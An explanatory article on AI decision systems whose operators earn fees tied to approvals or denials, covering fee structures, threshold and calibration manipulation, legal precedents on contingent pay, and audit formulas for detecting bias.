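# AI Decision Systems Whose Operators Are Paid for a Yes

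## What does it mean for an AI system's operator to be paid when the answer is yes?

An AI decision system takes in the facts of a case and returns an answer, such as that a claim is valid or that an applicant can have a loan. Insurers, lenders and public agencies often hire outside firms to do this work, and some of the contracts tie the firm's income to the answers. This problem is older than AI, since lawyers have long worked for a share of the damages they win, and bond rating agencies collect their fees from the companies selling the bonds. Software mostly adds scale, because changing one setting can shift thousands of answers at once.

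An operator (called a "deployer" in some laws) is the firm that runs such a system. A determination is a decision or recommendation on a single case, and the paying answer is the answer that earns the operator money. A contingency fee is a fee that is due only if a stated result occurs.

Suppose a government sets up a relief fund and hires a firm to run a model over 1,000 claims of $1,000 each. The firm earns $100 for every claim it approves. The developer that built the model may have licensed it for a fee that doesn't depend on its answers. The firm is the operator, the fund is the payer of both the firm's fees and the approved claims, and the claimant is the person judged. The loss from each mistake may fall on one of these parties or on someone outside the contract, such as the taxpayers who finance the fund.

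Wrongly approving a $1,000 claim costs the fund $1,100, including the operator's $100 fee, and leaves both the operator and the claimant better off. If the system wrongly refuses the claim, the claimant loses the $1,000 they were owed, the operator misses its fee, and the fund keeps its money. People appeal refusals but hardly ever approvals. Only the fund has a reason to object if the system approves too much, and it hired the operator so that it would not have to read the claims itself.

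In practice, one company often has more than one of these roles. Upstart, a US company whose AI assesses applicants for consumer loans, is both developer and operator. Its lending partners, mainly banks and credit unions, pay it, and the applicant is the person judged. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a partner that makes a loan may keep it, or Upstart may buy it, either to hold or to resell at once to institutional investors. A wrong yes can therefore cost a lender, an investor or Upstart money, and can also leave a borrower with a debt they cannot repay. A wrong no denies the applicant a loan and the lender the interest it would have earned.

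### The forms a fee can take

Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme for older people, hires private firms called recovery audit contractors (RACs) to look for mistakes in claims it has already paid, and pays them a negotiated percentage of each overpayment they recover. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that RACs got no other administrative funding, while Medicare's administrative contractors worked to a fixed annual budget. Critics said that paying RACs this way rewarded aggressive auditing and denials.

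RACmonitor's *How are RACs paid?* (2017) put the base rates at 9 to 12.5 percent of the amount recovered, or 14 to 17.5 percent for medical equipment. An auditor that recovered $10,000 from a hospital would have earned between $900 and $1,250. It had to return the fee, under what is called a clawback, if the finding was overturned at any level of appeal. The clawback works here because the hospital has good reason to appeal. In the relief fund, the answer that earns the operator its fee also pleases the claimant, so a clawback that depended on appeals would almost never take effect.

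The auditors' work is partly automated. In *Medicare Fee for Service Recovery Audit Program*, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, distinguishes automated reviews, which run at the system level, from "complex" reviews, which need qualified people. Automated reviews can use fixed rules with no AI, but the fee works the same way. CMS credits the auditors' reviews with saving $227.8 million in fiscal 2024.

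Upstart, for example, charges what is nearly a fee per approval. Its lending partners typically pay a percentage of the value of the loans they make through it, some with a minimum, and Upstart earns no percentage when a borrower turns down an approved loan. Upstart reports this income under platform and referral fees, which came to $284 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 78 percent of revenue.

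Under a share-of-savings contract, the operator takes part of what the payer saves. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, for example, CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lets firms earn money on requests they decline. In customer service, operators are often paid for each resolved ticket. Intercom charges its clients $0.99 when a customer gets an answer from Fin, its AI agent, and asks for no further help.

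The same price list shows that an operator can charge for both answers. When Fin vets sales prospects, Intercom charges $9.99 if the prospect meets the client's criteria and goes on to book a call or start a trial, and $0.99 if Fin disqualifies them. The difference between the two prices, here $9, creates the conflict.

An operator that collects the same fee whoever wins a dispute can still be paid for a yes if it also decides whether to accept the dispute. *No Surprises Act Arbitrators Vary Significantly In Their Decision Making Patterns* (Watts and Hoadley, June 2025) describes the firms that settle US billing disputes between insurers and out-of-network doctors, an example that does not depend on AI. Each firm sets a fee in advance, between $200 and $840 for a single dispute, and collects it whoever wins. But the same firm first decides whether the dispute is eligible for arbitration,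 and it earns the fee only if the answer is yes. Some of the insurers, providers and intermediaries whom Watts and Hoadley interviewed thought this encouraged firms to let ineligible disputes through.

Even with a flat fee, arbitration firms may have some incentive to favour one side, because the parties can propose or veto arbitrators. Watts and Hoadley found that firms which favoured providers tended to have more cases. The busiest firm they could identify in the first half of 2024 sided with providers more than 90 percent of the time, while the least busy, which handled under 1 percent of disputes, did so in a third of its cases. This is suggestive at best, because they had to infer each firm's identity from its fee and could do so for only 42 percent of the single disputes begun in 2024. If the pattern is real, a firm can lose future work through its rulings even though its fee per case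 is fixed. The firms' position is now unsettled anyway. CPR's *Feds Drop a Pair of No Surprises Arbitrators* reports that on November 4, 2026 federal departments refused to recertify two of the 17 firms, and that a bill in Congress would end the process.

An operator can also be paid for a refusal, and sometimes whether the paid answer is yes or no depends only on how the question is worded. A Medicare auditor is paid for a yes if the question is "was this payment a mistake?" and for a no if it is "was the hospital entitled to this money?" An ordinary insurer gains from refusing claims even if no contract mentions a fee, because it collects the premium before the claim arrives and keeps whatever it doesn't pay out.

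Lemonade, a US insurer that had automated roughly 55 percent of its claims by the end of 2025, acknowledges this in its annual report and says it works "to minimize incentives to deny legitimate claims". It passes part of the cost of claims to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and aims to donate leftover money to charities its customers choose. But the donations are at the board's discretion and have totaled a little over $12 million since 2017, so these measures only partly separate Lemonade's earnings from its decisions on claims.

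### Score, threshold and calibration

In many of these systems, a model produces a score and a separate rule turns the score into an answer. In the simplest case, the score is the probability that the claim is valid or that the borrower will repay. The threshold is the score above which the system answers yes. A false yes is a yes when the correct answer was no, and a false no is the opposite mistake.

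Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the thing proves true. Of all the cases scored 70 percent, about 70 percent should be true. Suppose the relief fund's claims fall into four equal groups, and a later investigation establishes which claims were valid:

| Score | Claims | Valid | Not valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| 40% | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| 60% | 250 | 150 | 100 |
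| 80% | 250 | 200 | 50 |

These scores are perfectly calibrated. If the fund considers a false yes and a false no equally bad, it should want the system to approve every claim that is more likely valid than not, which means a threshold of 50 percent. The system then approves 500 claims, 150 of them wrongly, and refuses 150 valid ones. The operator earns $50,000.

Now the operator lowers the threshold to 30 percent. The system approves the group scored at 40 percent, so approvals rise to 750 and the fee rises to $75,000. There are now 300 false yeses and 50 false noes. The scores have not changed, so any calibration test gives the same result as before.

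Of the extra 250 approvals, 100 went to people with valid claims, so an operator can defend the lower approval threshold in good faith. The other 150 cost the fund $150,000, and it paid another $25,000 in fees on all 250.

A low threshold alone doesn't prove that a system is tilted towards yes. If the money were for emergency food, the fund might think a false no a little more than twice as bad as a false yes, and then 30 percent would be about right. A threshold is tilted when it favours yes more than a fair weighing of the two errors would, ignoring the operator's fee.

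Changing the scores can have the same effect as moving the threshold. The table below adds two badly calibrated models, both with the threshold at 50 percent. One gives every group a score 15 points too high. The other is overconfident, so its low scores are too low and its high scores are too high.

| System | Scores for the four groups | Threshold | Approved | False yes | False no | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
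| Calibrated, neutral line | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50% | 500 | 150 | 150 | $50,000 |
| Calibrated, lowered line | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 30% | 750 | 300 | 50 | $75,000 |
| Inflated scores, neutral line | 35, 55, 75, 95 | 50% | 750 | 300 | 50 | $75,000 |
| Overconfident scores, neutral line | 5, 25, 75, 95 | 50% | 500 | 150 | 150 | $50,000 |

Inflating the scores produces the same 750 approvals as lowering the threshold, with the same errors on the same people. An auditor who tested only calibration would miss the lowered threshold, and one who read only the written threshold would miss the inflated scores. The overconfident model would also fail a calibration test, but at this threshold it makes exactly the same decisions as the calibrated model. The fault is therefore outcome-biased calibration, meaning probabilities or thresholds that err systematically toward the answer the operator is paid for,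 rather than bad calibration in general.

The distinction matters in practice when different firms control the score and the line. According to Upstart's annual report for 2024, each lending partner sets its own hard criteria, such as a minimum credit score, and these account for most denials on the platform. For the remaining applicants, Upstart's model estimates the risk of default, and a pricing model combines that estimate with the lender's target return and its cap on interest rates. The lender therefore controls much of the line, while Upstart, which earns the fee, controls the score. If Upstart's model underestimated the risk of default, more loans would qualify under the same rules. Finding out whether it does would require repayment data.

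### How this differs from ordinary selling

There is nothing wrong with a shoe shop recommending its own shoes, because the buyer knows the shop wants a sale and can try the shoes on. A software company that charges per user or by volume of use also wants sales, but it earns the same on a case whether the answer is yes or no. TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem* contrasts such pricing with fees per outcome, where the vendor often defines the success it bills for.

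This conflict arises only when the operator's income on a case depends on the answer and somebody else relies on that answer as a judgement. An investor who buys a loan relies on the default estimate, and a patient relies on the diagnosis. Neither can easily check the answer, and they may not know that a fee depended on it.

Operators' best reply is that accuracy is also profitable. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 attributes the company's growth to models that get better at "separating and calibrating risk", which lets it approve more people. This mechanism is sound. If a lender accepts only applicants with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying, and a crude model scores all 1,000 applicants at 85 percent, the lender approves nobody, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. A finer model might split the same people into 500 at 97 percent and 500 at 73 percent. The lender can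 then approve the first 500 without changing its standards, and the operator earns more without leaving anyone worse off.

An outsider can't tell from a rise in approvals alone whether the model has become better at separating good borrowers from bad or its scores have drifted upward, and drift is easier to produce. The bad loans do come to light eventually, and Upstart has its own money at stake, since it reported $1.06 billion of loans on its balance sheet at the end of June 2026. But the personal loans run for up to five years, so the origination fee comes much sooner than the evidence of whether they will be repaid.

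A fee can influence the answers at several points. The operator may choose which cases the system looks at, unless the payer restricts the choice. CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025), for example, limits Medicare's auditors to review topics the agency has approved. The operator or the developer picks the past cases the model learns from and sets the reward, the number that training pushes the model to increase. With a language model, someone also writes the prompt, the instructions that accompany each case. The fee can also influence where the threshold for a yes is set. Finally, staff can change an output before it takes effect, which is called a human override. They can favor a yes simply by checking every no and accepting every yes unchecked.

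## When do law and professional ethics forbid paying for a result?

Courts and professions faced this problem long before AI operators did, and their rules depend mostly on the role of the person who earns the fee. An advocate argues for one side, and everyone involved knows which. A judge decides between the sides. Witnesses and certifiers, such as auditors and property appraisers, supply facts that other people take as true. US law generally lets advocates take a share of the winnings but forbids paying the others based on the result. AI operators rarely fit neatly into one of these roles, so the reasons for the rules matter as much as the rules themselves.

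### Judges

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927). During Prohibition, Ohio let village mayors try liquor cases from anywhere in their county without a jury. North College Hill, a village of about 1,100 people, used this power in a county of more than half a million. Its mayor convicted Tumey of possessing liquor and fined him $100. The mayor received $12 in costs for the conviction and would have received nothing for an acquittal. Liquor cases earned him about $100 a month on top of his salary.

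The state's lawyers argued that such sums were too small to sway a judge, and that Tumey was clearly guilty and had received the minimum fine. The Court reversed the conviction anyway. It asked whether the fee might tempt "the average man as a judge" to neglect the burden of proof. That burden sets how strong the evidence must be before a court convicts, and the Court worried that the fee would lower the threshold.

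Tumey didn't have to show that the fee had influenced this mayor. The Court accepted that some mayors would ignore $12, but held that a defendant has a right to an impartial judge however strong the evidence against him. Requiring defendants to prove bias would also leave most of them without a remedy in practice, because a single verdict seldom shows why the judge reached it.

The mayor was also responsible for the village's finances, which the U.S. Supreme Court treated as a second reason to disqualify him. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the Court found this kind of conflict sufficient even without a personal fee, and disqualified a mayor whose court's fines and fees supplied a substantial part of the village's funds. In *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), it had allowed a mayor to hear cases where he had only judicial duties and drew the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted. An AI company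 can resemble Monroeville because its revenue depends on the system's answers, even though the engineer who sets the threshold draws a fixed salary.

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Connally v. Georgia* (1977) involved something even closer to a fee per approval. A Georgia justice of the peace, who had no salary, earned $5 for each search warrant he issued and nothing for a refusal. He estimated that he had issued some 10,000 warrants of all kinds since January 1973. When a lawyer asked whether the $5 entered his mind as he considered a warrant, he said it had and called this "only human nature".

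Georgia's highest court had upheld the system, reasoning that the fee was trivial and that *Tumey* did not apply because a magistrate considering a warrant hears only one side. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The second argument is relevant to the relief fund in the earlier example, where nobody argues against a claim before the system approves it. If anything, the fee is more dangerous without an opponent, because no one is there to point out weak evidence.

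The Court's reasoning rested on the fact that the magistrate gained by saying yes and not by saying no, and didn't depend on his unusual candor. In *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the principle as an objective test under which a judge must step aside when the probability of actual bias is too high.

### Advocates, witnesses and certifiers

In *Tumey*, the Court also said that a state may offer informers a percentage of the money recovered, since an informer only starts a case and somebody else decides it. The Court applied similar reasoning in *Marshall v. Jerrico, Inc.* (1980), where penalties for illegal child labor went back to the government office that assessed them. It allowed the arrangement because the official who assessed the penalty acted like a prosecutor, and an employer could contest the penalty before an independent judge.

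The same distinction applies to lawyers. The American Bar Association's Model Rules, which most states have adopted in some form, allow a contingency fee, in which the lawyer takes a share of the winnings, if the client signs a written agreement. They bar contingency fees for defending a criminal case, and for divorce work where the fee depends on securing the divorce or on the amount of alimony. According to the commentary to the rules, most states also forbid paying an expert witness a contingency fee. Such fees can be forbidden even for advocates. California bans paying lobbyists according to the outcome of the legislation or administrative action they work on, as the state's Fair Political Practices Commission explains in *Contingency Fees Prohibition*.

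There is a good case for contingency fees where the rules allow them. Suppose a lawyer takes ten cases worth $30,000 each, wins five and keeps a third of the winnings. The lawyer earns $50,000, or $5,000 per case, and the five clients who lost owe no fee. People who couldn't pay by the hour get a lawyer, who carries the risk of losing and has a reason to work hard even though the client can't judge the work. Mondaq's *Comments Would Limit Circular 230 Proposed Regulations* reports that the New York State Bar Association has made the argument about access for tax work too, warning that a ban could hurt low-income taxpayers who can't pay out of pocket.

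A contingent fee also gives the lawyer a reason to be accurate, at least in choosing cases. Someone else decides who wins, so a lawyer who takes hopeless cases works for nothing. The mayor of North College Hill decided cases himself and could earn his $12 by announcing a conviction. AI contracts can work either way. An operator paid when a borrower repays depends on the borrower, while an operator paid on approval can earn its fee by having its own system approve the loan.

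The rules are stricter for certifiers, because people outside the contract rely on what they sign. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) bars its members from taking contingency fees from clients whose financial statements they audit. The Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice, the US code for people who value property, forbid pay that depends on reporting a predetermined value or on how high the value is. An appraiser can therefore charge $500 to value a house, but can't make the fee conditional on the value reaching the sale price. A bond rating is also a certificate, although the seller of the bond pays for it.

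Tax preparers are harder to classify because they work for the taxpayer, as an advocate does, but what they write usually becomes the result, since the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) accepts most returns as filed. From 1994, Treasury Circular 230, the rules for people who represent taxpayers before the IRS, barred contingency fees for original returns. In 2007 the Treasury extended the ban to most refund claims because it feared that preparers would take aggressive positions, hoping to escape an audit. It made exceptions for work on IRS audits and court cases. In both, an official examines the claim before the taxpayer can rely on it, so a preparer's optimism is less dangerous.

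Gerald Ridgely, an accountant, sued over the ban on contingent fees for ordinary refund claims, meaning those filed before the IRS starts an audit. In *Ryan, LLC et al v. Geithner et al* (2014), better known as *Ridgely v. Lew*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia struck down that part of the ban. The court based its decision on a statute, originally from 1884, that lets the Treasury regulate people who represent taxpayers. It held that an accountant who only prepares and files a claim does not yet represent anyone, so the IRS had no authority over the fee. The court did not decide whether such fees are ethical. The IRS chose not to appeal, as Berry reported in *IRS Concedes Defeat on Circular 230 Contingent Fees* (2014).

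In December 2024 the Treasury proposed deleting the old rule and instead classifying contingency fees for preparing returns and refund claims as "disreputable conduct" (Federal Register, 2024). The Treasury argues that it can punish such conduct whether or not the practitioner is representing a client at the time. It also notes that the AICPA and many state accountancy boards already prohibit these fees. The proposal has apparently not become final.

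The judge in *Ridgely* also observed that the ban didn't apply to people who prepare refund claims but never practice before the IRS. This limit matters for AI because professional rules bind only members of a profession, and software companies usually don't belong to one.

### Traffic cameras paid by the ticket

Red-light cameras are probably the closest precedent for an automated system whose operator is paid for each yes. Under a 1998 contract with San Diego, a firm that later became part of Lockheed Martin installed and calibrated the cameras, developed the film and judged from the photographs whether a driver had run a red light. It earned $70 per citation, or half of what the city collected if that was less. The Washington Times (2001) put the fine at $271 and reported that the same company took $32.50 of every $75 ticket in Washington, D.C.

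If the company saw no violation, the case ended and the city never reviewed it. If it saw one, it printed a citation with a police sergeant's name already on it, and an officer looked at the evidence only after that.

Several drivers challenged their red-light camera tickets. In *San Diego Motion to Dismiss* (2001), Judge Ronald Styn treated the company as "a neutral evaluator of the evidence" rather than an advocate, and said it should have no financial interest in the outcome. He noted that it had moved the pavement sensors at three intersections without telling the city. He found no violation of due process, but considered the evidence too untrustworthy to admit because of the fee combined with the lack of city oversight. In *San Diego Final Court Ruling* (2001), he added that it did not matter that the fee went to a company rather than a person. He dismissed nearly 300 tickets, according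 to the Associated Press' *Judge tosses tickets from red-light cameras*.

A higher court, the California Court of Appeal, later rejected drivers' argument that per-ticket fees made such contracts void. It ruled this way in *In Re Red Light Photo Enforcement Cases* (2008) because the cities had kept control over the camera sites, the criteria for a violation and the decision to issue each citation. The cities had also asked for the contingency fees, to limit their financial risk and give the vendor, by then called ACS, a reason to perform well. ACS had preferred flat fees. It presented evidence that it lost money on these contracts after expenses and didn't tie its employees' pay or bonuses to the number of citations.

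The drivers did show that four of the eight cameras in Beverly Hills ran with incorrect time settings for about four and a half months. They also showed that in Los Angeles, ACS wrote a memo linking the program's success to its $60 fee and to the choice of "productive approaches", meaning roads that served both safety and revenue. But the court treated the faults as ordinary human error, and Los Angeles kept the final say over its intersections.

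In considering whether the fees had corrupted the vendor, the court noted that there was no evidence that citation numbers differed between flat-fee and per-ticket contracts. This weakens the idea that a fee always distorts the answers, but the court did not find that the numbers were the same. The drivers had to prove their case, and nobody seems to have compared similar intersections under the two kinds of fee. The two courts also answered different questions. Styn had to decide whether evidence was reliable enough to convict drivers, while the appeal court would void a contract only if it clearly offended public policy.

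By then California's legislature had passed a law that, from January 2004, prohibited new camera contracts from paying vendors by the number of citations or by a percentage of the revenue. Some cities then agreed to a flat fee with a "cost neutrality" clause, which typically means the city never owes the vendor more than the fines bring in. If the flat fee is $6,000 a month and the fines come to $4,000, the vendor gets $4,000, and each further paid ticket earns it money until the fines reach $6,000. *California Cities Violate Flat Rate Contract Law*, from a news site critical of traffic cameras, counted at least fourteen cities with such clauses. The same site reported in *California Judge Declares Red Light Camera Program Illegal and Void* (2009) that a court commissioner had thrown out tickets in Santa Ana over a contract of this kind.

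California's rule for contested parking tickets is more tightly worded. Under the California Code (2023), a city that hires a company to supply hearing examiners must pay it a fixed monthly rate or a fee per notice processed, with no incentive based on how many notices the examiners uphold or deny. The Ohio Attorney General took much the same position in 1927, advising that *Tumey* did not disqualify a justice who received his fee whether the defendant was convicted or acquitted.

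### Which role does an AI system play?

The constitutional rule in *Tumey* applies only to governments, so a private lender can pay a fee per approval for its underwriting software without violating it. The Court's reasoning still helps show which fees are dangerous.

An AI coder is software that reads a patient's record and assigns the diagnosis and billing codes. It is most like a tax preparer because it works for the party that sends the bill. If the payer accepts most bills without examining them, the code in effect determines the payment, and a vendor that takes a share of the extra revenue has the same incentive that worries the Treasury.

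An AI underwriter is closer to an appraiser than to an advocate, because the lender wants an estimate of the risk of lending to someone. An appraiser who collected a fee only if the valuation let the loan go ahead would violate the appraisal standard, and a fee per funded loan works in roughly the same way.

An AI claims reviewer acts as a judge when its answer takes effect unless somebody appeals. Medicare's recovery auditors are a mixed case. They look for overpayments, as an informer would, and hospitals can appeal to someone else. But the auditors also make the first finding, much as Lockheed Martin did.

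Operators can reply that the system only advises because a human signs off. The California Court of Appeal gave this argument real weight, and regulators rely on the same idea. WICPA's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners* (2026) reports IRS guidance that final decisions on tax work "must always rest with qualified professionals". *Ward* indirectly weakens the argument, because the Supreme Court held there that the chance of a fresh trial before another judge did not cure the first judge's bias. However, a sign-off comes before the decision takes effect, so it could in principle prevent the harm.

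Whether a reviewer's check works depends on what the reviewer can see and how they treat doubt. One San Diego officer testified that he would issue a citation even when an obvious difference in gender made him 95 percent sure that the driver in the photograph was not the car's registered owner. His reason was that he wasn't 100 percent certain. The police had stopped this practice by the time of the ruling. In Beverly Hills, drivers received refunds because the cameras had the wrong settings, a fault that an officer looking at one photograph at a time could easily miss.

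Even a careful reviewer may not correct a system's bias toward approval. In the relief fund example, lowering the threshold raised the number of wrong approvals from 150 to 300. If a reviewer catches a third of them in either case, the fund still pays 200 invalid claims under the lowered threshold, compared with 100 under the neutral one. To remove that difference, the reviewer would have to know that the threshold was low and apply a stricter one.

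## How does a fee for each yes move the line between yes and no?

In the relief fund example, the operator lowered the threshold from 50 percent to an arbitrary 30 percent. An operator that cared only about money could calculate its threshold from the fee, the chance that someone catches a wrong yes, and the penalty if they do. When that chance is small, the calculated threshold can be far below the one that would be best for everyone.

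### The best threshold for everyone

Suppose a repaid loan leaves the lender and borrower a combined $250 better off, a loan that goes bad leaves them a combined $1,000 worse off, and refusing the loan changes nothing. Let b be the gain from a right yes, c the loss from a wrong yes, and p the probability that the borrower will repay.

A yes then brings an expected gain of p × b and an expected loss of (1 − p) × c. It is worthwhile when the gain is at least as large as the loss:

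p × b ≥ (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to p ≥ c / (b + c)

With b = 250 and c = 1,000, the threshold is 1,000 / 1,250, or 80 percent. Out of ten loans at that threshold, eight gain a total of $2,000 and two lose a total of $2,000. The operator's fee doesn't appear in the formula because it only moves money from the lender to the operator.

The standard rule is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, which Elkan (2001) put in general form for machine learning in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The rule can also be used to infer how someone weighs two errors from the threshold they choose. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer was 20 percent or more, but not if it was lower. He must think a missed cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In the same way, an outsider who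 knows a system's threshold can work out how its operator weighs a wrong yes against a wrong no.

The free machine-learning library scikit-learn has a tool that does this calculation, finding the threshold with the lowest business cost. In its example, accepting a bad borrower costs five times as much as rejecting a good one, which by the formula means a threshold of about 83 percent. The user supplies the costs, so an operator that entered its own fees and penalties would get the threshold that earns it the most.

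### The best threshold for the operator

The operator earns a fee f for each yes and nothing for a no. If a yes is wrong, there is a chance q that someone catches it, and the operator then pays a penalty k. The expected income from a yes is therefore f − (1 − p) × q × k. This is at least zero when:

p ≥ 1 − f / (q × k)

The table uses a fee of $100 and a 5 percent chance of catching a wrong yes.

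| Penalty (k) | Expected penalty for a yes that is certainly wrong (q × k) | Operator's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $50 | None, approves everything |
| $3,000 | $150 | 33% |
| $5,000 | $250 | 60% |
| $10,000 | $500 | 80% |

With a $1,000 penalty, the formula gives a threshold of −1. Every probability is above that, so the operator earns the most by approving every case, including those where it knows a yes is wrong. To match the 80 percent threshold, the penalty has to be $10,000, a hundred times the fee. A factor of twenty is needed because only one wrong yes in twenty is discovered. Another factor of five is needed because only one in five approvals at the 80 percent threshold is wrong, so the penalty for that one has to offset five fees on average.

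Catching more errors works as well as raising the penalty. If the payer caught half of the wrong yeses, a penalty of $1,000 would be enough.

The operator's formula contains neither b nor c, so the penalty has to be set to reflect the stakes. If a wrong yes cost $4,750 instead of $1,000, the best threshold for everyone would be 95 percent, but the operator would still use 80 percent. Percentage fees make this worse. On a claim five times as large, the fee would be $500, and the same $10,000 penalty would no longer give the operator a reason to refuse any claim of that size.

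One remedy is a penalty tied to the harm. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) models an AI provider that earns 20 percent of the value of its successful fixes, and adds an audit fine matched to the expected damage from defects. In a simplified version of the model, this combination makes the provider bear the cost of its mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the provider, its client and the client's employee all end up better off.

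### Why taking back the fee is not enough

A simple clawback, which takes back only the fee, never makes a no pay better than a yes. The penalty equals the fee, so k = f and the operator's threshold becomes 1 − 1/q, which is never above zero because q can't be more than 1. At q = 5 percent, the operator expects to keep $95 of the $100 fee even on a claim it knows to be false. If every error were discovered, it would keep nothing on such a claim, the same as it would earn from a no.

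Medicare's recovery auditors show how a payer can go further. They must return a fee if they lose at any level of appeal, whereas in the original pilot they had to return it only if they lost at the first level. CMS's *Statement of Work for the Part A/B Medicare Fee-for-Service Recovery Audit Contractor* (2021) also bars them from collecting a fee until the hospital has missed a deadline to appeal or lost twice. CMS can limit or end a contract if the auditor's accuracy falls below 95 percent, or if hospitals win 10 percent or more of first-level appeals. The possible loss of future work is the part of the penalty that can make it worthwhile for an auditor to say no.

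It is hard to know how large q is in practice. According to CMS's *RAC Status Document* (2008), hospitals and other providers had appealed 11.3 percent of the pilot auditors' overpayment findings by the fall of 2007, and appeals had overturned 5 percent of all findings. Calculating q from this would require knowing how many findings were wrong. If a tenth were wrong, appeals caught half of the errors, but if half were wrong, appeals caught only a tenth of them.

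Results from California suggest that appeals missed many of the auditor's errors. Appeals had reversed only 0.6 percent of the state auditor's findings under Part A, the branch of Medicare that covers hospital stays. But the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare's Recovery Audit Contractor (RAC) Program* reports that when CMS had an independent reviewer check a sample of the same auditor's denials of inpatient rehabilitation, the reviewer disagreed with 40 percent. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the sample covered one kind of care and some appeals were probably still pending.

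### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that the operator looks at one case at a time and cares only about expected income. Most of the factors it leaves out make operators more careful than it predicts.

An operator can lose the whole contract. Suppose the contract is worth $100,000 in future fees, and each detected error brings a 5 percent chance of losing it. This adds $5,000 to the penalty, enough by itself to raise the threshold to 60 percent. Damage to the operator's reputation with other clients works similarly. Both depend on someone noticing the error, so they have little effect where q is low. Legal liability can be much larger than the fee, but it is often hard to prove that an operator set the threshold too low on purpose.

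Professional conscience doesn't depend on q, because a person can regret a wrong yes that nobody else discovers. If the operator minded each wrong yes as much as losing $450, a penalty of $1,000 would be enough to move the line to 80 percent. But conscience may have less effect on automated decisions, because a loan officer faces each applicant, while an engineer may set a threshold once and never see the cases.

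Review costs can lower the operator's threshold for saying yes. If a refusal takes $50 of staff time to explain and defend, and a yes takes none, the operator's gain from saying yes rises from $100 to $150. With a $10,000 penalty, the threshold falls from 80 to 70 percent.

### Scoring a case again until the answer is yes

An operator can also leave the threshold alone and give refused cases more chances to pass it. If a case has a 10 percent chance of a yes each time the system scores it, the chance of five noes in a row is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent. An operator that scores the case up to five times and stops at the first yes will therefore get a yes 41 percent of the time. If it keeps only the last score, its records will show a case that passed the official threshold. Loan officers have done something similar with credit-scoring software.

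Repeating a request until it is approved works only if the answers vary. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models decide refund requests under written policies. One customer wanted a refund for a computer game after three hours of play, but the policy guaranteed refunds only for under two hours and left other cases to discretion. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in one of six tries. If that is its true rate, five tries would produce at least one yes about 60 percent of the time. However, Yao and colleagues deliberately picked close calls.

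Other experiments also found that the variation is concentrated in certain cases. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 disputes that had divided real judges to three leading models of 2024, twenty times each, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The most consistent model changed its answer at least once on 10.6 percent of the questions, and the least consistent on 50.4 percent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6 percent of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict, but around three in ten questions got the same verdict every time.

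Specialized decision models, which return a choice with a probability, may be even more consistent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports five runs of one such model on the same grading tasks. On one set of tasks, about 3 percent of the verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 40 and 60 percent.

An average approval rate can therefore be misleading when claims can be resubmitted. Suppose a system approves 10 percent of 100 invalid claims on the first try. If each claim has an independent 10 percent chance on every try, the system will approve about 41 of them within five tries. If the same ten claims always pass and the other 90 never do, it will still approve only ten.

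Repeated scoring is acceptable if the operator fixes the number of tries in advance and counts all of them. When the operator takes the majority of five scores, a case with a 10 percent chance of a yes on each try passes less than 1 percent of the time. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95 percent of the time.

### Looking only for the errors that pay

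A firm can make only correct changes and still bias the total by choosing which errors to look for. Suppose 50 of a hospital's bills are $1,000 too low and 50 are $1,000 too high, so the mistakes cancel out. A firm that earns a share of any extra revenue then finds and corrects the 50 low bills. Every correction is right, but the insurer now pays $50,000 too much. An auditor who checked only the corrections would find nothing wrong. To detect the overpayment, the auditor would have to sample the bills the firm left alone. DxID, a firm that searched patients' charts for diagnoses to bill, had this incentive.

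In the early Medicare audits, which look like another example, the fee probably doesn't explain all of the imbalance between overpayments and underpayments. In fiscal 2007, about 96 percent of the money the auditors corrected was overpayments and 4 percent was underpayments. CMS gave two reasons for the low share of underpayments. Underpayments made up only about 9 percent of improper payments by its own estimate, and the auditors had experience only in finding overpayments, so they had to build new software to find underpayments. The auditors also earned a fee for correcting either kind.

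There is better evidence that the fee steered auditors toward expensive claims. About 85 percent of the overpayments they collected came from inpatient hospitals, compared with 45 percent of improper payments in a random sample. CMS attributed this partly to the contingency fee, which made large claims the most profitable to review, and partly to its own ban on reviewing some other claims.

Small errors get less attention because reviewing them can lose the auditor money. Suppose one in five claims is entirely improper, a review costs $50, and the auditor keeps 12.5 percent of what it recovers. On average, a review earns the auditor 2.5 percent of the claim's value, so it loses money on any claim under $2,000. If Medicare did the same reviews itself at the same cost, it would break even on claims of $250.

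### When a no earns the fee

The formula can be reversed for an operator that earns its fee by refusing claims. Here p is the probability that the claim is valid, and q is the chance that someone catches a wrong refusal. A no brings in f − p × q × k on average and a yes brings in nothing, so the operator says yes only when:

p > f / (q × k)

With the same $100 fee and 5 percent chance, a $1,000 penalty gives a threshold of 200 percent, so the operator refuses everything. A $3,000 penalty gives 67 percent. Clawing back only the fee is again useless, because the threshold becomes 1/q, which is never below 100 percent. The same test applies to the recoupment rule in Medicare's WISeR pilot.

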